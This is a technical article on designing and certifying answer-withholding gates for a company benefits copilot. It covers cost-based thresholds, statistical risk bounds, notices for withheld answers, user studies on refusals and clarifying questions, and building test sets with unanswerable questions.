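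### When an answer is worth releasing

Chow's rule derives a threshold from the cost of mistakes. Let p be the probability that an answer is right, w the cost of releasing a wrong answer, and h the cost of withholding any answer, right or wrong. Releasing a right answer costs nothing. The expected cost of releasing is therefore (1 − p)w, and the gate should release the answer if this is less than h:

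(1 − p)w < h, or p > 1 − h/w

If withholding an answer loses 1 point relative to a right answer and a wrong answer loses 10, the threshold is 0.9. The earlier table of scoring rules reached the same threshold with a penalty of 9 because it measured the penalty from an abstention. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) gives the conversion. For a threshold t, a wrong answer scores t/(1 − t) points below an abstention and 1/(1 − t) below a right answer, which are 9 and 10 when t is 0.9.

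The table applies these costs to the benefits log, with invented results for a loose and a strict version of the complete gate. The sufficiency check stops 41 correct answers in both versions, as before. The later checks stop another 22 in the loose version and 85 in the strict one.

| Gate | Released | Wrong among them | Risk | Withheld | Right answers withheld | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
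| None | 1,000 | 370 | 37.0% | 0 | 0 | 3,700 |
| Loose | 615 | 48 | 7.8% | 385 | 63 | 865 |
| Strict | 523 | 19 | 3.6% | 477 | 126 | 667 |

The loose gate causes 385 units of harm by withholding answers and 480 by releasing wrong ones, compared with 477 and 190 for the strict gate. A copilot with no gate causes more harm than one that never answers, which would cause 1,000 units.

The strict gate is better even though it withholds twice as many right answers. It stops 92 answers that the loose gate releases, and 29 of them are wrong, so only 68 per cent are right, well below the required 90 per cent. The strict gate remains better as long as a wrong answer is more than 92/29, or about 3.2, times as bad as a withheld one.

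A builder can estimate w/h by asking the benefits office how many withheld answers it would accept to prevent one wrong one. The number may differ by topic. If the office would accept 4 for the gym subsidy and 100 for a pension transfer, the thresholds are 0.75 and 0.99. The office may also object to counting a cost when the gate stops a wrong answer. If only withholding a correct answer has a cost, the expected cost of withholding is ph, and the threshold becomes w/(w + h), or 0.91. The total costs fall to 543 for the loose gate and 316 for the strict one, so the strict gate is still better.

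Chow's rule needs accurate probabilities only near the bar, because the decision depends only on which side of the bar the probability falls (*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, 2020). With a bar of 0.9, it makes no difference whether an answer's true probability is 0.93 or 0.99, but an error that moves the estimate across the bar changes the decision. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and recommends a separate threshold for each class. For a copilot, this is a second reason to set thresholds by topic, since scores may be too high for pension questions but accurate for dental ones.

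The same rule can save work in a multi-step copilot. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) estimates the probability of success after each step of an agent that queries medical databases, and can stop the agent early. This saves the remaining steps when the gate would have withheld the final answer anyway. But an early estimate can also end an attempt that would have succeeded, so the builder should test the stopping rule on attempts that ran to the end before using it.

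### Certifying a limit on wrong answers

Sometimes people can't agree on how much harm withholding an answer does. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes fixing the highest acceptable risk instead and releasing as many answers as possible within it. Suppose the benefits office sets a limit of 5 per cent. The strict gate's measured risk of 3.6 per cent seems to meet it, but another 1,000 questions would give a somewhat different figure, and a certified limit allows for that variation.

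The builder starts with a calibration set of questions like those that users ask, with the copilot's answers marked right or wrong. For each candidate threshold, a program counts the n answers that the gate would release and the k of them that are wrong. It then finds the upper bound u, the highest true risk at which k or fewer errors would still occur 5 per cent of the time:

P(Binomial(n, u) ≤ k) = 0.05

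This is the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bound. A spreadsheet can compute it as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. The builder picks the threshold that releases the most answers while keeping u at or below the limit.

With 19 wrong answers among 523, the strict gate's upper bound is about 5.3 per cent, so it misses the 5 per cent limit. A gate with a true risk of exactly 5 per cent would make 19 or fewer errors about 9 per cent of the time, so the builder can't rule out that risk at 95 per cent confidence. With 17 errors the gate would have passed. A larger sample would also help, since the gate would pass with 25 errors among 700 released answers, which is nearly the same error rate.

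Even if a gate releases no wrong answers in testing, the builder needs enough answers to certify a limit on its risk. If the true risk were 5 per cent, n answers in a row would be right with probability 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 0.05 at n = 59. The builder therefore needs at least 59 released answers, not counting withheld ones, to certify a 5 per cent limit with 95 per cent confidence, and at least 299 to certify a 1 per cent limit.

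Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, correct for this by dividing the permitted 5 per cent chance of error by the number of thresholds, which the builder must list in advance. With 20 thresholds, each has to pass at 99.75 per cent confidence, and the smallest error-free sample that can pass grows from 59 to 117. Kotte avoids the correction by starting with the strictest threshold, relaxing it one step at a time and stopping at the first failure, so each test can use the full 5 per cent. In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv used a binary search, which needs about ten tests for 1,000 possible thresholds.

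These corrections cover only the thresholds. Builders also adjust prompts, swap checkers and refit weights after seeing the results, and no formula accounts for all of those changes. A safer method is to mark a second set of questions, keep it aside until the gate is finished, and compute the bound on it once. If the 1,000 questions in the benefits log had been that second set, the strict gate would have failed. The builder could then make the gate stricter, but would need new questions to certify it.

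Simpler bounds can be much looser. Hoeffding's bound adds a margin that depends only on the number of released answers:

u = k/n + √(ln(1/0.05) / (2n))

For the strict gate this gives 3.6 + 5.4, or 9 per cent. The exact binomial bound is nearly as easy to compute, so there is little reason to use Hoeffding's bound when each answer is either right or wrong.

### Conformal limits

Many recent papers instead use conformal risk control, a family of methods that choose a threshold from marked examples without assuming that the scores are calibrated. Builders should check which quantity the guarantee covers. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) limits the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer. The loose benefits gate would meet a 5 per cent limit on this measure, with a rate of 4.8 per cent, although 7.8 per cent of its released answers are wrong.

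The difference is larger when a system answers few questions. In one test on mathematics problems, Chen and Li set a limit of 6.5 per cent on wrong answers as a share of all problems. The system answered 41 per cent of the problems and got 7.1 per cent of all problems wrong, slightly above the limit, which holds only on average over many calibration sets. Of the answers it gave, 17 per cent were wrong, and this is the rate that would matter to an employee who sees only released answers.

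Standard conformal risk control can't directly limit the share of released answers that are wrong, because it requires a loss that moves in one direction as the threshold rises. Withholding a wrong answer lowers this share, but withholding a right one raises it. In *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, Lin and Dong (2026) give each released wrong answer a loss of 1 − a and each released right answer a loss of −a, where a is the limit. The share is within the limit if the losses total zero or less. They add a small safety margin and require every stricter candidate threshold to pass as well.

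For the strict benefits gate, the total is 19 × 0.95 − 504 × 0.05, or about −7. That is far enough below zero to cover the margin, so the gate could pass this test at 5 per cent even though it fails the exact binomial test. However, this test's guarantee is weaker because it holds only as the calibration set grows indefinitely. With a 15 per cent limit, the method released 46 per cent of answers on one question set and 59 per cent on another, 6 to 7 percentage points more than a method based on Hoeffding's bound. Hoeffding's bound is loose, which may explain part of that advantage.

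### The least share a gate must withhold

Some limits are out of reach unless the gate withholds a large share of answers, however good its scores are. Let m be the base error rate, a the limit on risk and c the coverage. The released answers may include wrong ones amounting to at most ac of all questions. The withheld answers can't contain more errors than there are answers, so they account for at most 1 − c. Together these must cover all the errors:

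m ≤ ac + (1 − c)

Rearranging gives the least share that the gate must withhold:

1 − c ≥ (m − a) / (1 − a)

For the benefits copilot, with m = 0.37 and a = 0.05, the floor is 0.32/0.95, or 33.7 per cent. A perfect gate would release all 630 right answers and 33 wrong ones. The strict gate withholds 47.7 per cent and would have to withhold slightly more to be certified.

Only better answers, not a change of threshold, can lower the floor. If the benefits office wrote the missing documents for the 240 unanswerable questions in scope, and the copilot answered 90 per cent of those questions correctly, the base error rate would drop to 15.4 per cent and the floor to about 11 per cent.

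Kotte proved a slightly more general form of the floor and tested it on six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The tasks included answering questions, classifying text and extracting names or structured data. On the question set NQ-Open, the average base error rate was 80 per cent, so meeting a 10 per cent limit would require withholding at least 78 per cent of the answers. When extracting structured data, the models were wrong only 3 per cent of the time and the floor was zero. In 159 combinations of model, dataset and limit where the base error rate was above the limit, even a simulated gate that was told which outputs were wrong always withheld at least as much as the floor.

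Certificates were rare under strict limits. In 716 combinations with limits of up to 20 per cent, which also varied the confidence score, Hoeffding's bound certified 51 and the best method certified 80. In the main run, none of the certified combinations exceeded its limit on the test data. The best method treats each marked answer as a bet against the claim that the risk is too high, and certifies the threshold if the winnings grow large enough. It helped most when there were few marked answers.

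The floor is calculated on the assumption that every wrong answer scores below every right one. Dong and Shinnou's results show how much imperfect scores add to it. They tested seven open models on TriviaQA with semantic entropy as the score, and split the questions into calibration and test sets 100 times. The table gives their results for five of the models at a 5 per cent limit, alongside the floor calculated from the base error rate. The share withheld is an average over the trials in which the exact binomial bound produced a threshold.

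| Model | Base error rate | Floor | Share withheld | Trials with no threshold, exact bound | Same, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 11.5% | 6.8% | 28.4% | 0 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5 (14B) | 8.8% | 4.0% | 37.9% | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 12.5% | 7.9% | 61.0% | 4 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 (3B) | 16.3% | 11.9% | 76.2% | 34 | 100 |
| Vicuna (7B) | 16.9% | 12.5% | 70.1% | 99 | 100 |

Llama 3.1 and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had almost the same base error rate, but the gate withheld more than twice as many of Qwen's answers. Evidently, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones better for Llama. A builder whose withholding rate is far above the floor should therefore look for a score that separates them better, while one whose rate is close to the floor needs a better model or better documents.

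When the method did find a threshold for Vicuna, in 1 trial of 100, the risk on the test questions was 5.7 per cent, above the limit. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because a trial with no threshold counts as a success, but it does mean that a certificate found after many failed attempts deserves less trust. The procedure in Dong and Shinnou's experiments also differs from the one in their proof. It takes its candidate thresholds from the calibration scores, keeps searching after a failure and makes no correction for the number of tests. A builder who wants the guarantee should use the corrected version.

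### Setting two thresholds together

Certifying each check in a two-threshold gate separately is stricter than necessary. Suppose one part of a copilot releases 400 answers with 8 errors and another releases 200 with 18. The second part has a risk of 9 per cent, but the whole system's measured risk is 26/600, or 4.3 per cent. Separate certification also requires splitting the permitted chance of error between the checks. *PASC* (2026) explains that, in language-processing pipelines, such a split is valid however the stages are related, but wasteful when the same examples are easy for each stage.

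*BalanceRAG* (Jia, Ye and colleagues, 2026) certifies two thresholds as a pair. A model first answers from memory, and the system releases that answer if its uncertainty is below the first threshold. Otherwise, the system retrieves documents and has the model answer again. It releases the new answer if its uncertainty is below the second threshold, and abstains if not.

The method lays out all pairs of thresholds on a grid. For each pair, it counts the released answers and the errors in the calibration set, then computes the probability of seeing so few errors if the true risk were at the limit. This probability was 9 per cent for the strict benefits gate, as mentioned above. A standard correction would divide the permitted chance of error equally among all pairs. With a 10-by-10 grid and a total of 5 per cent, each pair would get 0.05 per cent, and even an error-free gate would need 149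 released answers.

BalanceRAG gives the whole allowance to one starting pair. If that pair passes, its allowance moves to the neighbouring pairs that are one step looser. Safe pairs tend to be next to each other, so this puts the allowance where it is likely to be useful. Jia and colleagues use 40 per cent of the calibration set to choose the starting pair and the rest to run the formal tests. The system then uses the certified pair that releases the most answers.

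The table shows how many correct answers each method released with Llama 3.2 (3B) under different risk limits. The stage-by-stage method sets the two thresholds separately. A dash means the method found no threshold that met the limit.

| Method | TriviaQA, 11% | TriviaQA, 15% | SQuAD, 11% | SQuAD, 15% | NQ, 15% | NQ, 19% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 988 | 1,371 | – | 137 | – | 134 |
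| Always retrieve | 1,390 | 1,876 | 1,546 | 1,755 | 489 | 615 |
| Stage by stage | 1,028 | 1,917 | – | 1,744 | – | 590 |
| BalanceRAG | 1,643 | 2,073 | 1,484 | 1,745 | 447 | 615 |

Setting the thresholds together was never worse than setting them separately, and the advantage was greatest under strict limits. But always retrieving did as well as the cascade or better on SQuAD and NQ, where the model could answer few questions from memory. The main reason to use the cascade there would be to retrieve less often. BalanceRAG can also cap how often the model retrieves. When Jia and colleagues allowed Qwen2.5-7B to retrieve documents for at most 20 per cent of TriviaQA questions, the share it answered with documents fell from 36 to 17 per cent, and it released only 46 fewer right answers out of about 2,700. But their efficiency figures leave out the computation needed for the uncertainty scores.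 Semantic entropy requires generating several answers to each question, which could take more computation than the reduced retrieval saves.

The benefits copilot isn't allowed to answer from memory, so it can't use this cascade as it stands. It could use the same calibration method to set other pairs of thresholds, such as one for claim support and one for confidence. The guarantee, like the others here, would depend on correct marking and on future questions resembling those in the calibration set.

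A system can meet its overall risk limit and still do badly on one topic. In the example with 600 answers, the 9 per cent risk might come entirely from pension questions, where errors do the most harm. The benefits office should set a separate limit for such a topic and have enough marked answers to certify it. If the gate released 60 pension answers with one error, the upper bound on the risk would be nearly 8 per cent. To certify a 5 per cent limit with one error, the office would need 93 released pension answers. An ordinary sample would contain few pension questions, so the office should collect extra ones for the calibration set.

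## What the user receives when an answer is withheld

The strict version of the benefits gate withholds 477 of 1,000 answers and shows employees a notice instead. Depending on why the answer was withheld, an employee should reword the question, wait, open the plan documents or call the benefits office. The notice is usually their only clue about which to do.

### One message for many failures

Company copilots built with Microsoft Copilot Studio may show the same message for different failures, which hides the cause from the user. These copilots can search files in SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, and write an answer from the top three results. A Microsoft troubleshooting guide says the reasons for getting no answer include a search that finds nothing, a user who lacks permission to read the file, access rights that an administrator set up wrongly, a file that is too large, and a content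 filter that blocks the reply. In any of these cases, the user may see "I'm not sure how to help with that. Can you try rephrasing?"

Rephrasing a question might help if the search failed, but not if the user lacks permission to read the file or the file is too large. Unless the company has a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence, the copilot can't process SharePoint files over 7 MB, although the search still returns them. If the dental schedule were a 9 MB scan, employees couldn't get an answer about braces from it, however they worded the question.

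The operator may not learn the cause either. Missing permissions and faulty access settings produce no error message, and the system logs a blocked reply only if the builder has connected it to a separate monitoring service. The dashboard described in Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agent effectiveness* counts unanswered questions and shows error rates for each type of source. It gives reasons for poor answers in a sample, but not for unanswered questions. One customer wanted separate messages for a timeout and for missing information. A Microsoft support article attributes the problem to a product limitation and suggests a setting for a different kind of timeout, which occurs when the user stops replying.

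By default, a copilot that can't work out what the user wants asks them to rephrase at most twice, then passes the conversation to a live representative, according to Microsoft's *Configure the system fallback topic*. This is reasonable when the request is unclear, but an employee with a permissions problem would have to rephrase twice to no effect before anyone could look into it. Builders can change the default, and Microsoft's *Work with system fallback topics* suggests asking the user questions or offering categories instead.

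Copilot Studio handles many technical faults better, giving users error codes they can pass to an administrator, but some of its messages explain less than others. In Microsoft's published list, a copilot that has used up its prepaid capacity displays a message saying so and suggesting that the user try later, while one that hits a different capacity limit reports only that an error has occurred.

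When Google's search software skips an answer, it returns a code for the reason. The codes in *Class AnswerSkippedReason (0.18.0)* include no relevant content, no clear intent, a poorly grounded answer and a policy violation. A builder can show users a different notice for each code. A custom gate can do the same with little extra work, because its program already records which check failed.

### A notice for each cause

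The table gives sample notices for the benefits copilot.

| Cause | Response | Sample notice |
|---|---|---|
| Out of scope | Name the limit and the right contact | "I can only help with health insurance, leave and pensions. The payroll team answers questions about tax returns." |
| No document found | Name what is missing and offer a handover | "I couldn't find anything about hearing aids in the plan documents you can access. The plan may still cover them. Shall I ask the benefits office?" |
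| Documents in conflict | Show both sources without choosing | "The leave policy lets you carry over 5 days, but the staff handbook says 10. Both passages are below. I've asked the benefits office which is right." |
| Ambiguous question | Ask for the missing detail | "What is your grade? Your leave depends on it." |
| Low confidence | Show the source without the draft | "I found the rules on pension transfers but couldn't work out a reliable answer for you. Here is the section. A pensions adviser can go through it with you." |
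| Technical failure | Say that the question wasn't the problem | "The document search isn't working. You don't need to reword your question. Please try again later." |

An employee could easily read "I found nothing" as "the plan doesn't pay", so the second notice says that the plan may still cover hearing aids. The phrase "you can access" allows for a permissions problem without confirming one. Naming the forbidden file could reveal, for example, that the company has drafted redundancy terms. The log should still record the exact cause so that an administrator can correct a permission set by mistake.

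Before reporting a conflict, the gate should check the documents' dates. If one document has expired, the gate can ignore it and have the copilot answer from the other.

When the documents support only part of an answer, how the copilot should release that part depends on whether the missing part could change it. Suppose an employee asks how much parental leave they get and whom to notify. If the documents give the number of days but no contact, the copilot can safely give the number and say that it couldn't find the contact. But if an employee asks whether the plan covers physiotherapy and whether they need a referral, a missing referral rule might decide whether the plan pays at all. The reply should then begin with the gap: "I couldn't find out whether you need a referral, so please check before you book. The plan covers 8 sessions a year."

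A language model can word these notices, but it shouldn't choose the reason. *PassiveQA* (2026) uses a program to select the reason before the model writes anything, such as that the topic is missing from the knowledge base, or that the topic is there but the particular fact isn't. The model then writes a short refusal based on that reason, and if the text has fewer than 20 characters, the program substitutes a standard sentence. The model might still add an unsupported claim, such as that the plan excludes hearing aids. For a copilot with half a dozen reasons for withholding an answer, fixed sentences with a blank for the topic are safer.

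A handover should include the question, the retrieved passages and the check that failed, so the employee doesn't have to start again. If it includes the draft, it should mark the doubtful claim, because a busy adviser may otherwise forward the draft without checking it. The notice should also give an expected reply time.

Copilot Studio's dashboard separates handovers to a person into three types: those a business rule requires, those that follow repeated failures, and those the user requests. In Microsoft's example of a business rule, any transfer above $25,000 goes to a person. The benefits office could set a similar rule for pension transfers, and then treat only the handovers after repeated failures as a sign that something needs fixing.

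### When to ask a clarifying question

Some questions turn out to be ambiguous only after the search. In an example from *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026), a user asks whether "the language that descended from Common Brittonic" is still spoken. The question sounds clear until the retrieved passages mention Welsh, Breton and Cornish. A gate that checks for ambiguity only before the search would miss this ambiguity.

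If a question has only two readings, as with the dental and optical waiting periods, the copilot can answer both in one sentence without asking which one the employee meant. Asking makes more sense if the answer depends on something only the employee knows and there are too many possibilities to list, as with leave for each grade.

Builders can't count on the copilot's model to ask for clarification unprompted. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models on 1,000 questions, 575 of which had more than one valid reading. Nine of the models correctly flagged between 55 and 80 per cent of the ambiguous questions when told to judge ambiguity, but no model asked for clarification on more than 4.9 per cent of them when told to answer. With retrieved passages, that maximum fell to 2.4 per cent. GPT-4.1 flagged 75.5 per cent of the ambiguous questions but asked for clarification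 on only 0.3 per cent.

These are older models, and the instruction to answer may have discouraged them from asking. Their ability to recognise ambiguity is also weaker than it looks, because GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged about 52 per cent of the clear questions as ambiguous. A gate that asked for clarification every time GPT-4.1 flagged a question would interrupt about half of the users whose questions were clear. The builder can avoid many of these interruptions by having the model list the possible readings and asking the user only if the documents give different answers to them.

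A clarifying question can also make people less careful with the answer that follows. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or an apartment. Half answered two questions about their preferences before each recommendation, and the other half got the recommendation straight away. Everyone saw one recommendation that met all the stated requirements and two that each failed one requirement.

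| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions felt better understood and more satisfied, and saw less need to double-check. Their general trust in the assistant did not differ significantly. They were most likely to overlook an error in a part of the decision they had just discussed, accepting 60 per cent of these flawed recommendations compared with 43 per cent when the error was elsewhere. In the smart-lock case, a user might say they want to install the lock themselves. The flawed recommendation is for a lock they can install, but it takes two weeks to arrive and they need it within one.

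The experiment can't separate the effect of the questions on people's carefulness from that of the tailored recommendations, because participants received both together. Participants also faced no consequences for their choices, and people with money at stake might check more carefully. Still, a parent asking about braces could easily become less careful in the same way. If the copilot asks which dental plan the family has and then gives the rate for that plan, the parent may not notice that their child is too old to qualify. The gate should therefore rerun every check on the new draft, and the answer should state conditions that the clarifying question didn't cover, such as the age limit.

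### Verified answers and deliberate non-answers

On sensitive topics, a system can switch to an answer that people have approved in advance. *SafeGenChat*, by Aydin, Lakkaraju and colleagues, describes a chatbot for questions about HIV that chooses between text from a language model, a verified answer and a deliberate non-answer. A rule-based component returns the verified answers, which come from 47 question-and-answer pairs published by UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV/AIDS. The design also lists questions that the chatbot should not answer because they are unsafe, out of scope or potentially harmful.

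The language model, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, first drafts a reply using the two most similar verified pairs. A program then decides whether to use the draft:

1. It estimates the question's risk from keywords. For example, "medication" signals high risk and "die" signals unacceptable risk. If the risk is above 0.8, the question goes to the rule-based component.
2. The rule-based component also handles the first 15 questions, which gives the program reference answers for judging the model.
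3. After that, the program combines the model's confidence, its past agreement with the reference answers and the risk into one score. The draft must score above 0.5.
4. If a reference answer exists for the question, the draft's similarity to it must also be above 0.6. If none exists, the program accepts the draft.

The last rule is too lenient for a competence gate, because the model is most likely to be guessing when a question has no reference answer. Similarity is also a poor test of correctness, as the earlier examples with a single wrong number showed. Keywords can mislead too, since someone who asks whether people still die of AIDS may just want reassurance, and a dangerous question may contain none of the listed words.

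Granite Guardian, a classifier trained to detect harmful content, also made mistakes. When Aydin and colleagues ran it on the 47 UNAIDS pairs, it flagged three as harmful. They have not yet evaluated SafeGenChat with users, so it is useful mainly as a design to adapt.

The benefits office could write approved answers to its most common and most consequential questions, and the gate could return them word for word. Each answer would have to make sense on its own. One of the UNAIDS answers tells the reader to follow the advice in "question 11", which would mean nothing to someone in a chat. The gate would also need to confirm that the approved answer fits the employee's case, since two questions about leave may differ only in the grade they mention.

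GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, also sorts questions by intent and directs each to a suitable response (*Developing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026). After its pilots, 73 per cent of the app users surveyed found it useful and 64 per cent were satisfied (*5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government*, 2026). Those figures cover the service as a whole, so they don't show how people felt when it gave them no answer.

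### How people react to a refusal to answer

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 599 adults in the United States. Each participant saw a chatbot's responses to 18 general questions on topics such as health and law. For some participants the chatbot always answered, while for others it said two or four times that it was unable to. Half of the groups that saw refusals also saw a brief reason, either that the chatbot couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. Of the answers the chatbot gave, half were true and half were false.

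Participants rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5. The table gives the average for the messages that declined to answer.

| How often the chatbot declined | No reason given | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 18 questions | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 of 18 questions | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason for withholding an answer clearly helped when messages about withheld answers were rare. When they were more common, the improvement was small and could have been due to chance. In every group that saw these messages, participants were more satisfied with false answers than with no answer, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. A team that tuned its gate to maximise user ratings would therefore release more wrong answers.

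Although users disliked individual messages, their overall ratings of the chatbot, which included whether they intended to use it again, did not differ significantly between the groups. However, people with a strong need for definite answers rated the chatbot that always answered 0.41 points higher. These people also distinguished less sharply between true and false answers, so some of the strongest complaints about a gate may come from the users it protects most.

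Participants didn't rate the chatbot's answers as any more accurate when it sometimes admitted it couldn't answer. They were right, because the researchers had removed equal numbers of true and false answers. This was in effect withholding at random, and half of the remaining answers were false in every group. A working gate would make the released answers more reliable, and users might notice this over months, but the experiment couldn't test that.

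The benefits copilot would show notices far more often than the chatbot in the experiment, which declined at most 22 per cent of questions. A notice that gives only a reason probably won't satisfy employees who see one for almost half their questions. The sample notices above offer more by naming the missing fact and a next step. Nahar and colleagues cite work by Wester and colleagues in which people reacted better to informative or redirecting messages than to brief denials. But the surest way to reduce frustration is to show fewer notices, which for this copilot means writing the missing plan documents.

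### Warning labels on released answers

The copilot could release a doubtful answer with a warning instead of withholding it. A general warning does little to help users decide which answers to check. For example, Copilot Studio's default notice, quoted in a Microsoft FAQ, says that the copilot sometimes uses AI, which doesn't distinguish its good answers from its bad ones.

Nahar and colleagues cite an experiment in which warnings on individual answers, such as "I'm not sure, but...", made people less confident in a language model and less reliant on it. That helps if the answer is wrong, but it may also put people off a right one. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a similar problem with confidence scores, which in an earlier study brought users' trust closer to the system's real accuracy but didn't improve their decisions. If ten answers are each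 labelled 70 per cent likely to be right, about three are wrong, but the labels don't show which.

More detailed warnings can have the opposite of the intended effect. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment that compared several ways of displaying uncertainty. Marking it on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often. Marking it on the relations within an answer didn't raise agreement, but people clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches, apparently because they relied on the markings instead. Alongside its PowerPoint example, Microsoft also cautions that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises builders to test them with their actual users.

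Showing users sources seems to work better than showing them scores. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* cites a study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. However, *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that citations can also increase trust when they only weakly support an answer. A copilot should therefore show the source passage itself, and only after the gate has confirmed that the passage is relevant to the question.

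The benefits log allows a rough estimate of how well a warning label would have to work. The loose gate releases 92 answers that the strict gate withholds, and 29 of them are wrong. With the earlier penalties of 10 for a wrong answer and 1 for a withheld one, withholding all 92 gives a total penalty of 92. Suppose the copilot instead releases them with a warning label, and an answer that the employee disregards carries the same penalty as a withheld one. If employees still use all 63 right answers, the label gives a lower total only if they disregard more than 22 of the 29 wrong ones.

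People may not be that discerning. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, participants who were asked no clarifying questions wanted changes to 61 per cent of the flawed recommendations, but also to 39 per cent of the correct ones. If employees disregarded answers at those rates, the labelled answers would cost about 155. The comparison is rough, because those participants saw no warnings and some of the changes they wanted were matters of taste.

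A warning label is a reasonable choice if a mistake would do little harm and the employee can check the answer quickly, for example by reading one line about the gym subsidy next to it. For a pension transfer, the copilot should withhold the draft and either show the source or hand over to an adviser. An answer with a warning is still a released answer and has to count towards the gate's risk, because otherwise a team could meet any limit on wrong answers by adding warnings.

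## Testing the gate and keeping it reliable in use

A certified limit on wrong answers holds only if the test answers were marked correctly and future questions resemble the test questions. A builder has to check both conditions before launch and keep checking them afterwards.

### What the test set must contain

A test set needs answerable questions, questions plainly outside the scope, and unanswerable questions that closely resemble the documents. A test without the last kind would have missed the main weakness of the similarity gate that Feretzakis and Papaspyridis ran on a Raspberry Pi.

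Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues (2025), in *ELOQ*, generate questions of this third kind from a document in four steps:

1. A language model lists the document's main claims.
2. A program hides a third of the claims, and the model guesses them from the rest without seeing the document. This is repeated for each third, over several rounds, so the list drifts away from the original.
3. The model removes every guess that the document supports.
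4. It writes a short question about each remaining guess and discards any that the document can answer.

For the dental schedule, one guess might be that the plan refunds travel to the orthodontist, and the question would then be how much of a taxi fare it pays.

The researchers applied this to 2,000 news articles from 2024 and generated about 19,000 questions, roughly half of them answerable, for about $80. People checked 216 questions and agreed with the label on 94.9 per cent. The unanswerable questions were close to their source articles, which appeared in the top ten search results for 75 to 85 per cent of them, depending on the search method.

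When told simply to answer from the article, GPT-3.5 recognised 14 per cent of the unanswerable questions and Llama 3.3 (70B) recognised 71 per cent. A prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning raised these figures to 61 and 92 per cent, but it also told the models to say when the document couldn't answer a question, so the reasoning may not explain the whole gain. These models are now old, but the method works with any model and any documents.

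ELOQ checks each question against one article, but a copilot searches a whole collection, so a builder has to check that no other document contains the answer. ELOQ's final filter looks for people, places or other things that the document doesn't mention, so it may discard the hardest questions, such as whether the plan pays for replacement braces when the schedule mentions braces and replacement dentures separately. Someone in the benefits office should write questions like these by hand.

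*Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Peng, Choubey and colleagues, 2024) presents UAEval4RAG, a framework that covers six categories of unanswerable request. The table gives an invented benefits example of each, with the percentage of replies that an automatic judge rated acceptable in one of the paper's tests.

| Category | Example | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
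| Underspecified | "Am I covered?" | 17 | 30 |
| False presupposition | "How do I claim the childcare allowance?" (none exists) | 81 | 94 |
| Nonsensical | "How do I turn my pension into Tuesday?" | 46 | 79 |
| Modality-limited | "Show me a photo of the claim form." (text-only copilot) | 32 | 88 |
| Safety-concerned | "How do I fake a dental receipt?" | 58 | 76 |
| Out-of-database | "Does the plan pay for hearing aids?" | 81 | 95 |

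The acceptable responses depend on the category of request. When a request is underspecified, the copilot can refuse, ask for the missing detail or answer several interpretations. For a modality-limited request, it has to say that it can't handle that format. The team should report safety-concerned requests separately, because the safety filter handles them.

A test set with extra unanswerable questions gives a misleading overall risk unless the team reweights the results. Suppose it contains 300 questions of each kind. The gate releases 240 answers to answerable questions, 12 of them wrong, plus 24 answers to on-topic unanswerable questions and 3 to out-of-scope ones. The risk in the test is 39/267, or 14.6 per cent. At the same rates, the mix in the benefits log (700, 240 and 60) would give a risk of 8.2 per cent.

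### How marking errors change the result

People can mark a few hundred answers by hand. For larger sets, most teams use a program that compares each answer with a reference answer, or a language model as a judge. Both can mark correct answers as wrong, which raises the measured risk, or wrong answers as correct, which lowers it.

Suppose a gate releases 700 test answers and 30 of them are wrong. The exact binomial upper bound on the risk is about 5.8 per cent, so the gate fails a 5 per cent limit. If the judge misses a fifth of the wrong answers, it finds only 24, the bound drops to 4.8 per cent, and the gate passes. A larger sample wouldn't correct this, because the judge would still miss a fifth of the wrong answers. A measured risk of 5 per cent would mean a true risk of 6.25 per cent.

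The judge may also mark right answers as wrong. If r is the true risk, m the share of wrong answers that the judge misses and f the share of right answers that it marks as wrong, the measured risk is

o = r(1 − m) + (1 − r)f

In the example, an f of just 2 per cent would add about 13 false errors and raise the measured risk to 5.34 per cent. If the team knows m and f, it can recover the true risk:

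r = (o − f) / (1 − m − f)

This gives (0.0534 − 0.02)/0.78, or 4.3 per cent, which matches the 30 wrong answers in 700. But m and f are estimates, and the binomial bound doesn't allow for errors in them. If the result is close to the limit, people should mark every released answer.

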